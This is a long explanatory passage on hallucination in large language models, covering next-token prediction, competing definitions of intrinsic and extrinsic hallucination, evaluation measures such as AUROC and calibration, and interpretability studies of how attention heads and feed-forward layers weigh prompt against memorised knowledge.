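# Hallucination in large language models: intrinsic and extrinsic types, and why models fail to recognise their own hallucinated content

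## How language models produce text and where their knowledge comes from

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, a document or an instruction, it writes a reply one small piece at a time. The reply is usually grammatical and on topic, but parts of it may be false. Researchers call fluent model output a hallucination if it contradicts its source or if no available source supports it. Examples include a summary that reverses a claim in the original article and an invented birthday for an obscure person.

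In *A Survey of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with the existing source, from extrinsic ones, which the available source cannot verify. They also claim that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, hallucinates, that models have difficulty recognising hallucinated content in text, and that models seem to use knowledge "unconsciously", without accurate control over their use of internal and external knowledge. The claim about recognition rests on one benchmark, which Li, Cheng and colleagues introduced in *HaluEval* (2023), and four of that paper's five authors also wrote the survey. A March 2026 revision of the survey kept all four claims in their 2023 wording, so they need checking against newer systems. Checking them requires some understanding of how a model produces text and of a few measures that researchers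 use to score it.

### Next-token prediction

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. Given any text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can come next. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token, say 2.0 for Canberra, 1.3 for Sydney and 0.2 for Melbourne. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. This gives probabilities that add up to 1: 0.60 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.10 for Melbourne.

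A decoding procedure picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it returns Canberra every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten produce Sydney. Either way, the procedure appends the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new distribution for the longer text, and this repeats until the reply ends. A wrong token becomes part of the input for everything after it. If sampling picks Sydney, continuations that fit Sydney become more probable, such as remarks about its harbour.

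Most systems let the user or the developer adjust how random the draw is. The usual control is temperature, a number τ that divides every logit before the softmax:

p(w) = exp(u(w)/τ) / Σ exp(u(v)/τ)

where u(w) is the logit of token w and the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. At a temperature of 0.5, Canberra rises to 0.78 and Sydney falls to 0.19. At a temperature of 2 the two stand at 0.47 and 0.33. As Jurafsky and Martin note, a temperature close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities reach a threshold p, and draws from those. With p at 0.9, Melbourne drops out.

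The decoding rule has a limited effect on hallucination. The benchmark paper *HalluLens* (2025) reports results from HaluEval 2.0, a set of 8,770 questions in fields such as biomedicine and finance. Hallucination rates were 26% under greedy decoding and 34% under top-p sampling. About three quarters of the higher rate therefore remained without random sampling, so sampling cannot be the main cause. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a model that ranks "Sydney" highest as the capital of Australia will make that error every time.

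### Training

The probabilities come from the network's weights, which are numerical parameters learned during training. Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

Most of this happens in pre-training. The network receives running text, largely from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss, or size of the error, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. In the example above, a text that continues with Canberra yields a loss of 0.51, and one that continues with Sydney a loss of 1.20. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the observed token becomes more probable in that context. The network acquires factual knowledge as a by-product, because weights that encode the name Virginia Woolf help it predict what follows "The author of 'A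 Room of One's Own' is".

The training loss measures how well the model's predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true. A web page that names Sydney as Australia's capital pushes the weights towards Sydney in the same way that an accurate page pushes them towards Canberra. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pre-training text has no labels marking statements as true or false; the network is given only examples of fluent language. Errors in spelling and bracket matching disappear as models grow because both follow regular patterns. A stranger's birthday doesn't, so the network can learn what a date looks like and where it belongs in a sentence but still have no basis for predicting the date itself.

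In the research paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday in day-month format, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong, but each followed the requested format, which illustrates that fluency does not depend on truth.

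Developers then train the network further to make it useful as an assistant. Instruction tuning continues the same next-token training on instructions paired with suitable responses. Training on human feedback takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the one people preferred more probable, though another model sometimes supplies the preferences. Many current systems also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. These stages change the weights and can change behaviour a great deal, including how often a model outputs "I don't know". The finished assistant still picks one token at a time from a distribution.

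### Parametric and contextual knowledge

Parametric knowledge is information that training has stored in the model's weights. Contextual knowledge is information in the prompt, such as the user's own words, a pasted article, or documents that a search tool has retrieved. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting does not update the weights. It changes only the context and the activity inside the network, so a fact in the prompt is available for the length of that conversation. Facts in the weights persist even after they go out of date. Correcting them takes further training or direct editing of the weights, and Zhao and colleagues describe reliable methods for this as an open research problem.

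Closed-book question answering tests the knowledge stored in a model's weights, because the model is given only the question. In open-book question answering, the model can also draw on documents. According to Zhao and colleagues, closed-book accuracy rises with model size and training data, while good retrieved evidence can let a smaller model beat one ten times its size. However, outdated documents can cause wrong answers.

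Models use knowledge from the prompt and from their parameters together. For example, a prompt might contain a short story in which Australia moves its capital to Perth, followed by the question of what the capital is. The story makes Perth a more likely answer, while the weights favour Canberra. The network combines both influences into a single distribution over next tokens, so the chosen token doesn't show which influence was stronger. The right answer depends on whether the user is asking about the story or about the world. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a study of hallucination detection, accordingly treats avoiding hallucination as balancing knowledge from the prompt against knowledge from the parameters. The survey's criticism of uncontrolled use of knowledge concerns this balance.

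### Layers, attention and hidden states

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one variant, the decoder-only transformer, as the standard architecture of OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, though it notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

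Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, divide a language model's computation into three phases. The network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Finally, unembedding converts the last vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

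Each layer contains several attention heads and a feed-forward network, and all of them work by addition. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l) is the token's hidden state after layer l, a(l) is the combined output of the attention heads, and f(l) is the output of the feed-forward network. The running total that passes up through the layers is often called the residual stream.

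An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For the current token, it computes a weight for that token and each earlier one, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. In the story about the moved capital, a head at the end of the question might give "Perth" a weight of 0.7 and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining words, so most of the information it adds would concern Perth. The feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately, using parameters that stay fixed after training.

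Earlier words in the prompt can therefore influence the token being written only through attention heads. This is why researchers who study outputs that contradict a source document tend to look at attention first. But contextual and parametric knowledge don't divide cleanly between attention and feed-forward layers, respectively, because heads have trained weights of their own and feed-forward layers process whatever the heads have brought in.

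Researchers can also apply the unembedding step to hidden states from intermediate layers. This shows which token the network would rank highest if it stopped at that layer, and how the probability of Canberra rises or falls from one layer to the next.

Researchers study hidden states because these states can hold information that never appears in the output. The network computes its final distribution from the last hidden state, so the distribution cannot contain more information than that state and may contain much less. Liang and colleagues illustrate this with a mathematics question given to Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Its sampled answers were wrong but agreed with one another, which suggested certainty, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single example, and larger experiments are needed to establish how general the pattern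 is.

### Probes, AUROC, calibration and chance

The standard tool for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property, such as whether an answer is correct, from the hidden state vector alone. A researcher collects hidden states from many answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the probe to the labels. A simple probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. For example, suppose the probe has weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. A toy hidden state of (2, 1) gives a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82 that the answer is correct. A hidden state of (0.5, 1.5) gives a sum of −1 and a probability of 0.27. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property, but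 not whether the model uses it.

Researchers usually evaluate probes and other detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, a detector of correct answers might give three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

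AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83, even though they would then represent quite different probabilities. Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and 80 are correct, it is well calibrated on those answers. If only 55 are correct, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

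A well-calibrated model can still produce false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday could assign equal probability to all 365 days. It would be perfectly calibrated, but any date it sampled would almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved more generally that pre-trained models meeting a calibration condition must hallucinate at some minimum rate on arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose truth nobody could work out from the training data.

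Accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a baseline, such as chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing. Chance accuracy is 50% on yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer and 25% on questions with four options, so a score of 58% is poor on the first test but respectable on the second. The baseline is higher when one answer is more common. If 40 out of 200 texts contain a hallucination, a detector that labels every text clean scores 80% without detecting any hallucinations. Small tests are also harder to interpret, since guessing on 100 balanced yes-or-no questions will quite often produce 55 or more correct answers.

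## How a statement is classed as intrinsic or extrinsic

Intrinsic and extrinsic describe how a statement relates to a source, so classifying a hallucination means comparing the output with that source. An evaluator first splits the output into claims small enough to be simply right or wrong, then decides whether the source entails each claim, contradicts it or does neither. A source entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the source is. Claims that the source entails are faithful, claims that it contradicts are intrinsic hallucinations, and claims that it neither entails nor contradicts are extrinsic hallucinations.

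Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give a short news text that can serve as a source. According to this text, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the initial outbreak in 2014, and scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA to produce it. Suppose a model summarises the text as "In 2021 the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine, a Merck product, after scientists had sequenced Ebola's DNA." The sentence contains four claims:

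- The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine. The text entails this.
- The approval came in 2021. The text gives 2019, so this is an intrinsic hallucination.
- Merck makes the vaccine. The text names no manufacturer, so this is an extrinsic hallucination, although it is true.
- Scientists sequenced Ebola's DNA. The text entails this too.

A single label for the whole sentence would hide that half of it is faithful. Splitting text into claims also changes the measured hallucination rate. A long answer with one hallucinated claim counts as one out of one when whole answers are labelled, but as one out of perhaps twenty when each claim is labelled.

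### Origins in summarisation research

The two types come from work on programs that summarise documents. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the document did not count. They classed a hallucination as intrinsic if it misrepresented material from the document, and as extrinsic if it added material that the document did not contain.

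Maynez and colleagues give the example of a news article about Zac Goldsmith, a British politician whose party had just picked him to run for mayor of London. The article names Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic, because the name and the office both appear in the article but the system combined them wrongly. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith. This error is extrinsic, because the name Nigel appears nowhere in the article.

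This differs slightly from the test set out above. The article doesn't establish whether Khan had ever been mayor, so it doesn't strictly contradict the summary. Ji and colleagues, who cite the earlier paper for their categories, call output intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source can neither support nor contradict it. By that definition, "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is extrinsic. Most later work uses their definitions, so intrinsic rates from 2020 are hard to compare with newer ones.

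Maynez and colleagues collected five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC articles. Four came from different systems, and the fifth was the article's introduction, written by a BBC journalist. Three annotators checked every summary, and a hallucination counted only if all three marked at least one word in common. Of the best system's summaries, 73% contained a hallucination. Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in 64% of its summaries and intrinsic ones in 17%, and some contained both.

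The journalists' own summaries did no better, with 77% containing hallucinations. Nearly all of these hallucinations were extrinsic, since the journalists knew things about the story that the body of the article left out. Even the 7% of their summaries with intrinsic hallucinations were not necessarily wrong. An article might mention Barack Obama and the office of President of the United States without connecting them. A journalist who then writes "President Obama" has combined material in a way that the article doesn't support, but the statement is true. This kind of hallucination rate therefore measures how often summaries depart from the article, whether or not what they say is true.

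In a second round, Maynez and colleagues had annotators use Wikipedia and Google to check whether the hallucinated summaries were true. They found that more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were false.

Human checking of this sort is slow, so researchers often use an entailment classifier, a model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The classifier that Maynez and colleagues trained labelled 42% of the best system's summaries as entailed by the article, 38% as neutral and 20% as contradictory. Its scores correlated with the human judgements of faithfulness at 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the standard measures of similarity to a reference summary reached 0.20 at most. But the classifier also labelled 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradictory, nearly three times the share in which annotators had found intrinsic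 hallucinations. It was trained on pairs of single sentences, which may explain why it did poorly with whole articles.

### Additions that are true

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked more closely at unsupported additions. In one of their examples, an article about asylum seekers refers to a speaker only as "Mr Juncker". The summary generated by BART, a summarisation model, has "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". The article doesn't include his job title or first name, but both are correct and useful to a reader who doesn't know him.

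Cao and colleagues labelled 2,838 entities (names, places, dates and numbers) in 800 of BART's summaries. An annotator first checked whether the article entailed the entity. If it did not, the annotator searched for evidence online and marked the entity as true or false, counting anything unverifiable as false. Entities that misrepresented something in the article, such as a number attached to the wrong event, went into a separate intrinsic category. The article supported 68% of the entities. Another 15.5% were extrinsic but true, 14.8% were extrinsic and false or unverifiable, and 1.9% were intrinsic. Just over half of the extrinsic hallucinations were therefore true, compared with fewer than one in ten in the earlier study.

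The two studies used different systems, but the unit of judgement probably accounts for part of the gap. The annotators in the 2020 study accepted a summary as true only if all the information in it was true, so they would reject a summary with three correct additions and one wrong name. The unit also affects the overall hallucination rate. BART's summaries contained about 3.5 entities each, and about 32% of the entities were hallucinations of some kind. If hallucinations occurred independently, about 75% of the summaries would contain at least one.

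Cao and colleagues also tried to separate true additions from false ones automatically. They computed two probabilities for each entity *e*:

p_prior(e) = P(e | c)

p_post(e) = P(e | c, S)

Here *c* is the rest of the summary and *S* is the article. The prior comes from a language model without access to the article, and the posterior from one with access. They assumed that the article should add little support for a factually wrong entity. With invented numbers, "Jean-Claude" might have a prior of 0.90 and a posterior of 0.95, because the surrounding words already make that name likely, while a wrong first name might have 0.02 and 0.03. Their classifier found the 20 labelled entities most similar in these probabilities and in whether they appeared in the article, then assigned the majority label.

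The classifier judged correctly whether an entity was a hallucination 93.1% of the time. Checking whether the entity's words appeared in the article scored 92.9%, so the probabilities added almost nothing to that decision. On whether an entity was true, the classifier scored 91%, against 81% for the word check. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because about 85% of all the entities were true if supported entities count as true, and labelling every entity true would have scored about the same.

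### Source status and truth

Faithfulness is agreement with the given text, and factuality is agreement with the world. Ji and colleagues note that some researchers had used the input document as the standard of fact, which makes the two indistinguishable. If the world is the standard, a statement can be true or false whether the source supports it, contradicts it or does neither.

| Relation to the source | True in the world | False in the world |
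|---|---|---|
| Source entails the claim (faithful) | The article dates the first approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019, and the summary repeats the date. | The article dates the initial Ebola outbreak to 2014, and the summary repeats the date. The first known outbreaks were in 1976. |
| Source contradicts the claim (intrinsic) | The prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding. The model answers 1998. | The article dates the vaccine's approval to 2019. The summary gives 2021. |
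| Source does neither (extrinsic) | The article mentions "Mr Juncker". The summary adds that he is President of the European Commission. | The prompt asks about Storyhouse, a non-existent bookshop in Hong Kong. The model describes its collection of novels. |

The Google answer is correct but still counts as an intrinsic hallucination. Whether it is a fault depends on what the user wanted. Someone who asks when Google began, and has the year wrong, is better off with 1998, ideally with a note about the discrepancy, but someone who asks what year a particular document gives needs 2001. *HalluLens* gives a more extreme example, in which a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and the user asks where they took place according to the document. "Paris" is where the Games were actually held, but it doesn't answer the user's question.

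Tolerance for true additions varies in the same way. Ji and colleagues report that it is very low in summarisation and in writing text from data tables, where users need the output to match the input. It is higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply that added nothing to the previous message would be dull.

### Which text counts as the source

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the two types with two answers that a public language model gave on 19 March 2023. In the intrinsic example, the model's judgement about how two people, Cindy and Amy, are related conflicts with the input. Spotting such a conflict can take some reasoning. For example, if Amy is Bob's wife and Cindy is Bob's daughter in the prompt, the model might answer that Cindy is Amy's daughter-in-law. No sentence in the prompt directly contradicts this, so the reader has to work out that a husband's daughter is a daughter or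 stepdaughter, whereas a daughter-in-law is the wife of one's child. This requires only the prompt and the ordinary meanings of the words, so the answer is clearly an intrinsic hallucination.

In the extrinsic example, the model gives a wrong meaning for RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This label is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues define extrinsic hallucination as information that cannot be verified from the available source, and a web search would show that the answer is wrong. The answer is extrinsic only if the source is the prompt alone and the prompt doesn't explain the abbreviation. If the user had included a glossary with the correct expansion, the same answer would contradict the source and be intrinsic.

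Ji and colleagues class a wrong explanation of a financial term as intrinsic, although the other survey classes a very similar mistake, a wrong explanation of a technical term, as extrinsic. In Ji and colleagues' example, a system asked about the Dow Jones Industrial Average describes it as an index of 30 major US stock indexes, when it tracks the shares of 30 companies. They list this as intrinsic because research on question answering mostly treated world knowledge as the source.

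The source was easier to identify in older systems, which each did a single job. A summariser's source is the article, and the source for a program that writes sports reports from statistics is the table. A dialogue system's source is the conversation so far and any background text it receives. Ji and colleagues give the example of a basketball table in which the Houston Rockets have 18 wins and 5 losses. Reporting their record as 18–4 is an intrinsic hallucination, while adding that they have won six of their last seven games is extrinsic, because the table has no column for recent form.

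For language models that do all these jobs, *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes a general rule that the source is whatever content the model receives, such as the prompt, including any worked examples or retrieved documents in it. This settles the RLHF case but fails for ordinary conversation. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" neither entails nor contradicts the answer "Canberra" or the answer "Sydney", so both count as extrinsic hallucinations, as does nearly every informative reply to a short question. Maynez and colleagues had restricted their definitions to tasks with a source document, and remarked that open-ended writing "requires the model to hallucinate text". Once chatbots made open-ended requests the norm, the old definition of extrinsic no longer separated good answers from bad ones.

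*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still defines intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations by comparison with a source document, and warns that extrinsic content can often be accurate.

### Two replacements for the missing source

One way to address this is to check statements against real-world facts as well. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that categories designed for single tasks don't suit general-purpose assistants, and divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes them up. Calling Sydney the capital of Australia is a factuality hallucination, while calling Canberra the capital is correct. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the answer's own logic.

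The categories can overlap. In one of the survey's examples, a retrieved passage describes the Nile as a north-flowing river in northeastern Africa. An answer that said the river flows south would be both unfaithful to the passage and false. Another survey, *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, also makes factual truth part of the definition. It divides hallucinations into conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output and with established world knowledge.

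HalluLens objects to this, arguing that factuality needs an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find and is sometimes controversial, whereas hallucination concerns whether a model's output agrees with the information the model had access to. It therefore keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but changes the source that output is checked against. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the input. HalluLens treats factual error as a separate problem that overlaps with hallucination.

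The HalluLens definition excludes some outputs that were previously classed as hallucinations. For example, Ji and colleagues class a real person's phone number reproduced from the training data as a hallucination because it is not in the input, but HalluLens does not, because it is in the training data. Reproducing the number is still a breach of privacy.

Background facts added to a summary are harder to classify. Juncker's title is almost certainly in the training data of any large model, so it is not extrinsic under the training-data definition. But HalluLens describes intrinsic hallucination as including content that the input doesn't support, as well as content that contradicts it. Read literally, this makes the title intrinsic, even though it conflicts with nothing in the article. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by combining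 the training-data definition of extrinsic with the older, narrower definition of intrinsic as direct contradiction. Under those definitions, Juncker's title is neither type of hallucination. The taxonomy's example of an extrinsic hallucination is a sentence about hunters wiping out the "Parisian Tiger" in 1885, in which both the animal and the event are invented. Contradiction is also generally the more useful test for intrinsic hallucination, because a reader can check it against the prompt alone.

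### Outdated facts, inherited errors and lucky guesses

The schemes differ most clearly on facts that have changed since training. HalluLens gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023 and which is asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model answers that they were in Tokyo in 2021, which was correct when its data ended but became wrong after the 2024 Paris Games. If the answer is checked against the prompt, it is an extrinsic hallucination, because the question neither supports nor contradicts it. The factuality scheme classes it as a factuality hallucination, while HalluLens does not count it as a hallucination because it matches the training data. If a search tool had placed an article about the Paris Games in the prompt, the same answer would contradict the input and count as an intrinsic hallucination.

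For the user, the answer is wrong under either label, but the distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the model. HalluLens notes that training a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, while supplying documents adds knowledge but may not change the model's tendency to invent things. The distinction also affects which errors a model could be expected to recognise. A model whose training ended before the Paris Games has no record that they took place, so it cannot detect this error as it might detect a date that nothing in its training supports. At best, it can warn the user about the age of its data.

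Errors in the training data are harder to classify under the HalluLens definition. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital because some web pages did. The factuality scheme counts this as a hallucination. HalluLens does not, since it accepts support from any part of the training data, even if other parts disagree. This is generous, because the training data runs to trillions of tokens, including jokes, fiction and conspiracy theories, and probably contains a sentence to support most short, common mistakes. Two models could give the same wrong answer, and only the one whose training data did not contain the mistake would be hallucinating. One reason to accept this result is that the remedy for a model that repeats a common error from its training data is better data, whereas a model that invents an error has a different fault.

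The HalluLens definition of extrinsic hallucination handles lucky guesses better than a factuality test does. A model that repeatedly guesses Adam Kalai's birthday, as DeepSeek-V3 did, will be right about once in 365 attempts. A factuality test would mark that answer correct and the rest wrong, although the model produced them all in the same way. Under the HalluLens definition, all the answers, including the correct one, are extrinsic hallucinations if the birthday is missing from the training data.

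### Training data that nobody can inspect

Applying that definition requires knowing what was in the training data, which developers of leading models rarely publish. Even someone with full access would need a substantial research effort to search trillions of tokens for anything that supports a claim, in any wording or language.

HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in for training data it cannot access. It assumes that most advanced models were trained on Wikipedia and generates questions from its pages, which a model should therefore be able to answer. An answer that disagrees with the page counts as an extrinsic hallucination. Like a factuality test, however, this method compares the output with a reference work. If a model gives a date that differs from Wikipedia's because another website in its training data gave that date, the test will record a hallucination even though the answer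 does not meet the definition of one. The practical differences from a factuality test are that HalluLens limits its questions to material the model was presumably trained on and records refusals separately from wrong answers. A 2026 proposal to sort errors by whether rephrasing the question recovers the right answer also needs no access to training data.

HalluLens tests how models handle information outside their training data with questions about things that don't exist, such as the Storyhouse bookshop. This method comes closest to testing the definition directly. Nobody can list everything in a model's training data, but it can't include an account of a shop that the testers have just made up, unless the name happens to belong to something real. A confident description of the shop is therefore an extrinsic hallucination by the HalluLens definition. The scheme that separates factuality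 from faithfulness has no extrinsic category, so it classes the description as a factuality hallucination. The method cannot be extended to mistakes about real people and places, because a page in the training data that the testers haven't seen may support what the model wrote.

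## How models come to contradict the text in front of them

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts text in the prompt, even though that text contains the right information. One common explanation is a conflict between context and memory, in which the answer stored in the model's weights overrides the one in the prompt. Other contradictions, such as attaching a person's name to the wrong office, can occur even when the weights store nothing relevant.

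### How context and memory add up

A model adds together the outputs of its attention heads and feed-forward networks, so each one contributes to the logit of every token. Some attention heads, called copying heads, raise the logits of the tokens they attend to, which makes the model more likely to repeat words from the prompt. Other heads and the feed-forward networks contribute associations learned in training.

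In the earlier example, a story moves Australia's capital to Perth and the user then asks what the capital is. Suppose the components contribute these amounts (the numbers are invented):

| Component | Perth | Canberra | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Heads that recall facts from training | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Total logit | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.5 |

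The largest single contribution is the 2.8 for Perth, but Canberra has the highest total because two sets of components support it. The softmax gives Canberra a probability of 0.65, Perth 0.29 and Sydney 0.06, so greedy decoding returns Canberra, which contradicts the story. If the copying heads contributed 1.5 times as much, Perth's logit would rise to 4.4 and its probability to 0.62, and greedy decoding would return Perth, which matches the story.

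Real networks are more complicated because they rescale the total before unembedding, and their later layers respond to what earlier layers have added. Changing one component therefore also changes the contributions of others. To find out which components matter, researchers disable or amplify them and see whether the answer changes.

### Disabling attention heads

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the competition between memory and prompt inside two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They kept only questions about capital cities that a model answered correctly from memory, and put a false statement before each one, such as "The capital of France is Rome." Answering "Paris" then indicates that the model relied on memory, while answering "Rome" indicates that it relied on the prompt.

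Their results suggest three stages. Feed-forward networks in the early layers first add associated information to the hidden states of words such as "France". Attention then carries the content of the question to the last position in the prompt, where the model generates its answer. Finally, heads in the middle and late layers bring candidate answers to that position. When GPT-2 XL answered from memory, blocking attention to the false capital made the remembered answer more probable, but blocking attention to the country in the same false statement made it less probable. Remembered answers therefore also depend on attention to the prompt, apparently because the early layers have already added the association with Paris to the hidden state of "France".

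Jin and colleagues used the term "memory heads" for heads that favour the remembered answer and "context heads" for those that favour the prompt's answer. To measure each head's effect, they ran a model on the normal prompt and on a version with an unknown-word token in place of the false capital. They then reran the normal prompt with one head's output taken from the altered run, and recorded how much the gap between the two answers changed. They ranked the heads by this effect and set the outputs of the most influential heads of one type to zero.

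Disabling context heads raised the average share of remembered answers across eight models from 49.7% to 93.7%. Disabling memory heads raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. These are large effects from removing a small part of each network, and good evidence that the heads help determine whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt.

Instructions were less dependable than disabling memory heads. When Jin and colleagues rewrote the false statements as short documents, LLaMA2-7B gave the document's answer only 4.0% of the time. Telling it to rely on the document lowered this to 2.2%, while disabling memory heads raised it to 73.4%. However, the researchers did not test how disabling heads affects a model's other abilities.

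Whether a head acts as a "memory head" or a "context head" also depends on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) ranked the heads of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, by how much disabling each one changed the answer when a single sentence contradicted the model's memory. Two of the top four had the opposite effect when the contradiction was a coherent paragraph. Disabling one of these raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. The effects of disabling several heads also did not add up. With a coherent false paragraph, disabling the best head raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and disabling the best three raised it to 0.24, but disabling the best ten raised it only to 0.14. The same head can evidently support either the model's memory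 or the prompt, depending on what earlier layers have put into the hidden state.

### Losing information after reading it

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. This is closer to ordinary use than questions about capitals, which have one-word answers and false contexts. They used answers from Llama2-7B-chat in RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators had marked the hallucinations. The retrieved text was accurate, so the errors came from how the model used it.

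One study computed two scores for each answer. The context score measures how similar the final hidden state of the token being written is to those of the 10% of document tokens that an attention head attends to most. The memory score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the distribution over next tokens, which is calculated by applying the unembedding before and after the network. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher memory scores on hallucinated answers.

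A low context score could mean that the heads attended to the wrong part of the document, or that they attended to the right part but the information had no effect on the output. To find out which, Sun, Zang and colleagues checked which passage received the most attention while the model was writing each hallucinated span. GPT-4o judged it to be the relevant passage in 77.5% of cases, so in most of these errors the model located the right text but failed to use it.

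To test for causation, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise, and did the same to 32 other heads in the same layers. They also multiplied the output of five late feed-forward networks by ten, and compared the effect with that of amplifying neighbouring networks. In both experiments, altering the suspect components reduced the probability of truthful answers significantly more than altering the comparison components did. This supports the competition account, but a tenfold increase is far outside a network's normal operation, and making a truthful answer less likely isn't the same as reproducing a natural hallucination.

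In a second intervention, Sun, Zang and colleagues did the opposite, strengthening the copying heads and weakening the late feed-forward networks whenever the two scores indicated a likely hallucination. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers as more truthful than the originals, though the gain was limited. Used together to detect hallucinations, the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.75 on Llama2-7B's answers in RAGTruth, compared with 0.73 for the best existing method they tested.

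The two studies differ on feed-forward networks. Jin and colleagues found that disabling them in late layers had little or no effect, while Sun, Zang and colleagues found that those in late layers were a main source of hallucination. This may be partly because the interventions differed, since a component whose removal has little effect can still harm the output when amplified to ten times its normal strength. The models and tasks also differed. Both studies find that attention heads matter and that the decisive competition happens mostly in the later layers.

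Newer models show the same timing. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, applied unembedding at every layer of models from four families, including Qwen3 and Ministral-3. In all four families, the probabilities of the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

### Following a wrong document and ignoring a right one

Early behavioural tests gave very different estimates of how often models answer from memory when it conflicts with the text in front of them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped one name for another in passages, and models still gave the remembered answer 47% of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues instead supplied fluent passages that contradicted the models' memory, and the models followed these 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*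 (2026) attributes the gap between these results to the quality of the evidence. A passage with a swapped name was written about someone else and only asserts the new answer, while a fluent passage supports it throughout.

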